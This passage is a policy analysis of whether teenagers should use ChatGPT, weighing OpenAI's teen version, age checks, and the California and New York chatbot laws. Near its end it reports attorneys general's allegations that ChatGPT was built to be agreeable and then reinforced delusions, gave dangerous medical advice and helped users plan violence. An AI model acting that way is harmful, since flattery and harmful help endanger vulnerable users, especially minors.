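Fairplay made a more general demand in September 2025. Its director, Josh Golin, said OpenAI should not target ChatGPT at minors "until it is proven safe for them". Taken literally, this would allow a 16-year-old to sign up for a product made for adults, but it would clearly rule out a version called ChatGPT for Teens.

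A milder option is to restrict only the features that make a chatbot seem like a friend. Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, supported a New York senator's bill to do this, saying that "no one under 18 should use unsafe AI companion chatbots", according to the New York State Senate. A homework helper with no companion features would still be allowed. Steyer's organisation can support the bill and still oppose ChatGPT for teens, because its testers found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend.

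### Who has to prove what?

Under OpenAI's policy, critics have to show that its protections are inadequate, usually after teenagers have started using its chatbots. Golin would require OpenAI to show that the protections work before teenagers get access. OpenAI is in a much better position to judge this because it has the chats, alerts and error rates, while outsiders have to pose as teenagers and guess how well the protections work.

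It is hard to decide what "proven safe" means. Millions of teenagers use ChatGPT, and a few will come to harm whatever OpenAI does, so a standard of no harm would amount to a permanent ban. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill close to that standard, AB 1064, sponsored by Common Sense Media. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). A company could hardly rule out such behaviour for any current chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said he wanted one that would let young people use AI safely.

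A more workable standard would set targets that outside testers can check. For example, ChatGPT might have to give a crisis referral in 95% of the cases where psychiatrists think one is needed, the rate Common Sense Media's testers already expect. OpenAI might also have to publish how often it mistakes teenagers for adults. It could meet targets like these within months, so teenagers kept off chatbots until the safeguards are proven would not necessarily have to wait until they turn 18.

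How strict the standard should be depends on which mistake is worse. A few teenagers may die if OpenAI lets them in too early, while most of those kept out for a year too long can probably learn to use AI later. That difference is a good reason for caution, especially with 13-year-olds.

But waiting would also take away the help teenagers get from ChatGPT now. A RAND study found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (reported in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Some of them would be better off talking to a person, though others may have nobody to talk to. Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT in 2022 would have been much easier than removing them now, when many already rely on it.

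### Would teens go somewhere worse?

OpenAI's main reply, which Lauren Jonas gave Axios in August 2026, is that teenagers without a safe space will go to "a less safe model experience".

Her argument defeats a ban only if enough teenagers switch to other chatbots and those chatbots are sufficiently more dangerous. Suppose 100 teenagers lose access to ChatGPT. If 50 of them move to another chatbot and the rest stop using chatbots, the total risk rises only if the other chatbot is more than twice as dangerous. The threshold is 1.25 times as dangerous if 80 switch, and about 3.3 times if 30 switch.

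This calculation assumes that the teenagers who switch face the same risks as those who stop. But the teenagers most attached to a chatbot may be the most vulnerable and the most determined to find another, which would strengthen Jonas's case. The calculation also ignores any benefit teenagers get from ChatGPT.

The alternatives to ChatGPT are not obviously worse. Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers tested ChatGPT and three rivals in 2025 and found that all four often failed to recognise mental health problems. Some teenagers would also get AI at school, since Google had just turned on its Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom when OpenAI launched its teen version, according to Axios. But a little-known companion app with no safety staff could easily be much more dangerous than ChatGPT.

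If OpenAI barred teenagers, their easiest alternative might be the adult version of ChatGPT. A 15-year-old could enter a false birth date and get an account with weaker protections than she has today. This supports Jonas, because a teen version gives teenagers less reason to lie about their age. But OpenAI is responsible for its own age checks, so it can't treat their weakness as something everyone else has to accept.

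Jonas's argument is also much stronger against a ban by OpenAI alone than against a law that applied to every large chatbot. If only OpenAI excluded teenagers, they could open Gemini within a minute. Under the law, they would have fewer and less convenient choices, and some would probably give up.

#### What Australia and Character.AI could show

Australia introduced the first national age limit on social media in December 2025, for children under 16. It covers Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other platforms, which closed 4.7 million accounts as a result, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709* (2026). So a law can remove many accounts, but the count doesn't show whether the children stopped using social media, opened new accounts with false ages or moved to platforms the law doesn't cover.

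Even good data from Australia would be an imperfect guide to chatbots, because teenagers may switch chatbots more readily than social networks. A girl who leaves Instagram for another app has to persuade her friends to join her, while a chatbot works just as well without them.

Character.AI is a closer comparison because it withdrew a chatbot from teenagers who were already using it. There seems to be no public count of where they went. The case for excluding teenagers would be stronger if most stopped using chatbots or moved to stricter products, but Jonas would have the evidence she needs if many moved to companion apps with fewer protections.

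The Pew Research Center finished its survey of American teenagers' chatbot use in October 2025, about seven weeks before Character.AI's deadline, so it doesn't cover what users did afterward. A new survey could ask former Character.AI users what they use now and how often they still talk to a character or a companion.

OpenAI can also test part of the argument with its own data by checking whether teenagers keep using the teen version after age prediction moves them there from an adult account. If many leave, they are probably looking for something less restricted, and a total ban would presumably drive away more. If nearly all stay, a safe version does seem to keep them, as Jonas believes.

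### What age checks cost

Any rule that treats teenagers differently requires companies to work out who is a teenager, so adults may have to give up some privacy too. Mistakes are more serious under a ban. An adult whom OpenAI wrongly puts in teen mode still has a useful chatbot, but a ban would leave her without one until she proved her age. A company with an adults-only rule therefore needs a more accurate age check than OpenAI does, or it has to accept that many teenagers will get through.

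Digital rights groups disagreed about California's new social media law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed the law partly because it thought age limits would threaten the privacy and free speech rights of everyone in the state. An adult who wants to ask anonymously about an illness or a political cause has good reason to dislike showing ID first. EPIC, a privacy group that also opposes flat bans on minors, supported the final law because it restricts manipulative features and lets children keep their accounts.

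California's chatbot law relies on age information from the user's device to limit the intrusion. From January 2027, a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, will require apps to request an age bracket from the operating system or app store. Whoever sets up the device enters the age, so users don't have to send a selfie to every chatbot company. This will work well when a parent sets up a 13-year-old's phone, but less well when a 16-year-old sets up her own laptop.

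New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lets a company take a user's word that she is a minor but not that she is an adult. The company must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government ID or that lets the user stay anonymous to the company. It must also delete the information immediately after the check. Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, deletes images within seven days, which may be too slow to meet that requirement.

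### What lawmakers chose

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The three laws below are the most relevant to OpenAI's argument, and none bans general-purpose chatbots for teenagers.

| Law | Signed | Main rules start | Effect on general-purpose chatbots for teens | Highest civil penalty |
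|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1119 | 10 September 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Allowed, with time limits and other protections | $15,000 per affected child |
| California's AB 1709 | 10 September 2026 | January 2027 | Little, since it restricts social media feeds | $50,000 per affected minor |
| New York's S9051B | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Allowed if the company removes 12 kinds of feature | $25,000 per violation |

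#### The abandoned ballot measure

California's chatbot law came partly from an alliance between OpenAI and Common Sense Media. In January 2026 they merged their separate ballot initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would have required age checks and parental controls, banned advertising aimed at children, and restricted simulated romance and emotional manipulation, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

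Other campaigners objected to the content and the process. In a letter described by EPIC, a coalition argued that the protections were too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. It said a company with OpenAI's record "does not get to write the rules". A critic quoted by LAist complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the groups it had been working with.

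The partners dropped the measure, but legislators built on its framework in SB 1119. This gave critics the public process they had asked for and produced a law based partly on OpenAI's proposal.

#### California's SB 1119

The law is named after Adam Raine and covers "companion chatbots". Its definition is broader than that term suggests and includes any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (2025) named ChatGPT as an example when the state first adopted the definition, and OpenAI's letter of support treats the bill as applying to ChatGPT. A company might try to avoid the law by arguing that its teen version can no longer meet users' social needs.

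The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies either find out users' ages and protect the minors or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies can also exclude minors, which exempts them from most of the law's duties, including the audits. A small company may well decide that exclusion is cheaper, so a law that OpenAI praised for preserving access could reduce the number of chatbots open to teenagers.

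Companies that admit minors will have to:

- assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them;
- refer a child who may be at risk of self-harm to a crisis service;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
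- turn off push notifications by default;
- limit a child by default to one hour in a single session and two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults. This is a large change from OpenAI's current reminders, which a teenager can ignore. A teenager whose parents never link their account will have to keep the two-hour limit. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI supported tools for parents to limit use but did not mention these default limits.

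The law also addresses much of the argument about memory. A chatbot may not carry earlier conversations into later ones by default for children under 16. It may do so for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has effective controls against the added risks. However, the definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, so a chatbot could remember that a 14-year-old had mentioned self-harm without remembering unrelated details.

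Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text is weaker and doesn't always require a parental alert. When a company decides that a threat is credible and imminent, it can notify a parent on a linked account, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both.

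The legislature weakened other parts of the bill too. The June version required an audit every year, while the final law requires the first by January 2029 and then one every two years. The June version also let families seek punitive damages, which the final law doesn't mention. Families can sue only over certain duties, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. The June version would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data, but under the final law the public will get only a high-level summary.

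The law also appears to leave a gap in the first half of 2027. It deletes California's existing rules for users whom companies know to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement rules start on 1 July. Unless legislators fix this, companies may have fewer specific duties towards children during those six months.

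#### California's social media law

AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day, bars platforms from giving users under 16 addictive feeds or autoplay. A platform can let them keep their accounts if it removes these features. The definition reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) covers feeds of media "generated or shared by users", so the law does not apply to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. It would probably have applied to Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video app.

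The two laws support Jonas's claim that AI is not social media, at least in how California regulates them. The state restricted feeds in AB 1709 and companion behaviour in SB 1119. Only the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce AB 1709, whereas families can sue under SB 1119.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* that Meta, TikTok and Google have challenged AB 1709 in federal court. If they win because the court objects to the age checks, SB 1119 could be at legal risk too, since it relies on the same system to determine users' ages.

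#### New York's S9051B

New York's law covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which clearly includes ChatGPT. A company may offer 12 kinds of "unsafe" features only to users it has verified as adults. An adult who refuses the check should therefore get the same restricted version as a teenager.

Some of the prohibitions are uncontroversial, such as those on promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep secrets. Others would change ordinary conversations. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, suggest that it has human emotions or present anything as its personal opinion, even if asked for one. This year ChatGPT told testers that its favourite colour is "probably deep blue", an answer it could no longer give a minor.

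The rule on memory conflicts most directly with OpenAI's approach. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The text makes no exception for safety, so ChatGPT apparently could not consider a teenager's mention of self-harm a few days later. This protects privacy but could make a reply more dangerous. The attorney general can write regulations under the law and should address this problem before the law takes effect.

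Tech:NYC, an industry group, said the law could restrict tutoring and homework help, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). The Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. This seems exaggerated, because ChatGPT can explain photosynthesis without flattering the user or claiming to have feelings. The law also exempts some tools for research or technical assistance if they cannot discuss anything else.

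But the industry has a point about the wording. The law bars a chatbot from implying that it has a professional relationship with the user, and a program that introduces itself as "your tutor" may do that. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company could exclude New York's teenagers rather than test the law in court. OpenAI declined to comment on the law, so it is unclear how ChatGPT for Teens will change in New York.

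#### Congress

The federal proposal closest to a ban is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. The Kids Online Safety Act, which OpenAI has endorsed, mainly concerns the design of online platforms. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Levy wrote in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

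O'Leary cited "the absence of federal action" as a reason for OpenAI to support California's bill. A national law would spare the company from building separate teen versions for California and New York. It could also replace stronger state rules with weaker ones, so OpenAI's support for a federal standard would mean little without details of what the standard would require.

### The lawsuits by eight attorneys general

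On 14 October 2026, a week after Common Sense Media published its test results, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and designed it to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Florida had sued in June.

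The states rely on consumer protection law, which New Mexico used successfully against Meta. They will try to show that OpenAI misled consumers about risks it knew of, so a promise about teen safety that turned out to be untrue could become evidence against the company.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It said it would keep working with experts and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The last point is a fair argument about legislation, since teenagers use other chatbots too, but it does not answer an allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own product. Most of the protections it listed began in September 2025 or later, so they are a weak defence of anything it told parents before then.

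Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders to change how ChatGPT works and strengthen its protections, along with penalties and damages. They are not simply asking for teenagers to be removed from it. Some of their demands have little to do with children, such as limits on developing self-improving AI models. If the cases go ahead, the states can ask for OpenAI's internal records, which may include how often age prediction and parental alerts fail. The lawsuits could produce those figures before California's first audit, which may not be finished until 2029.
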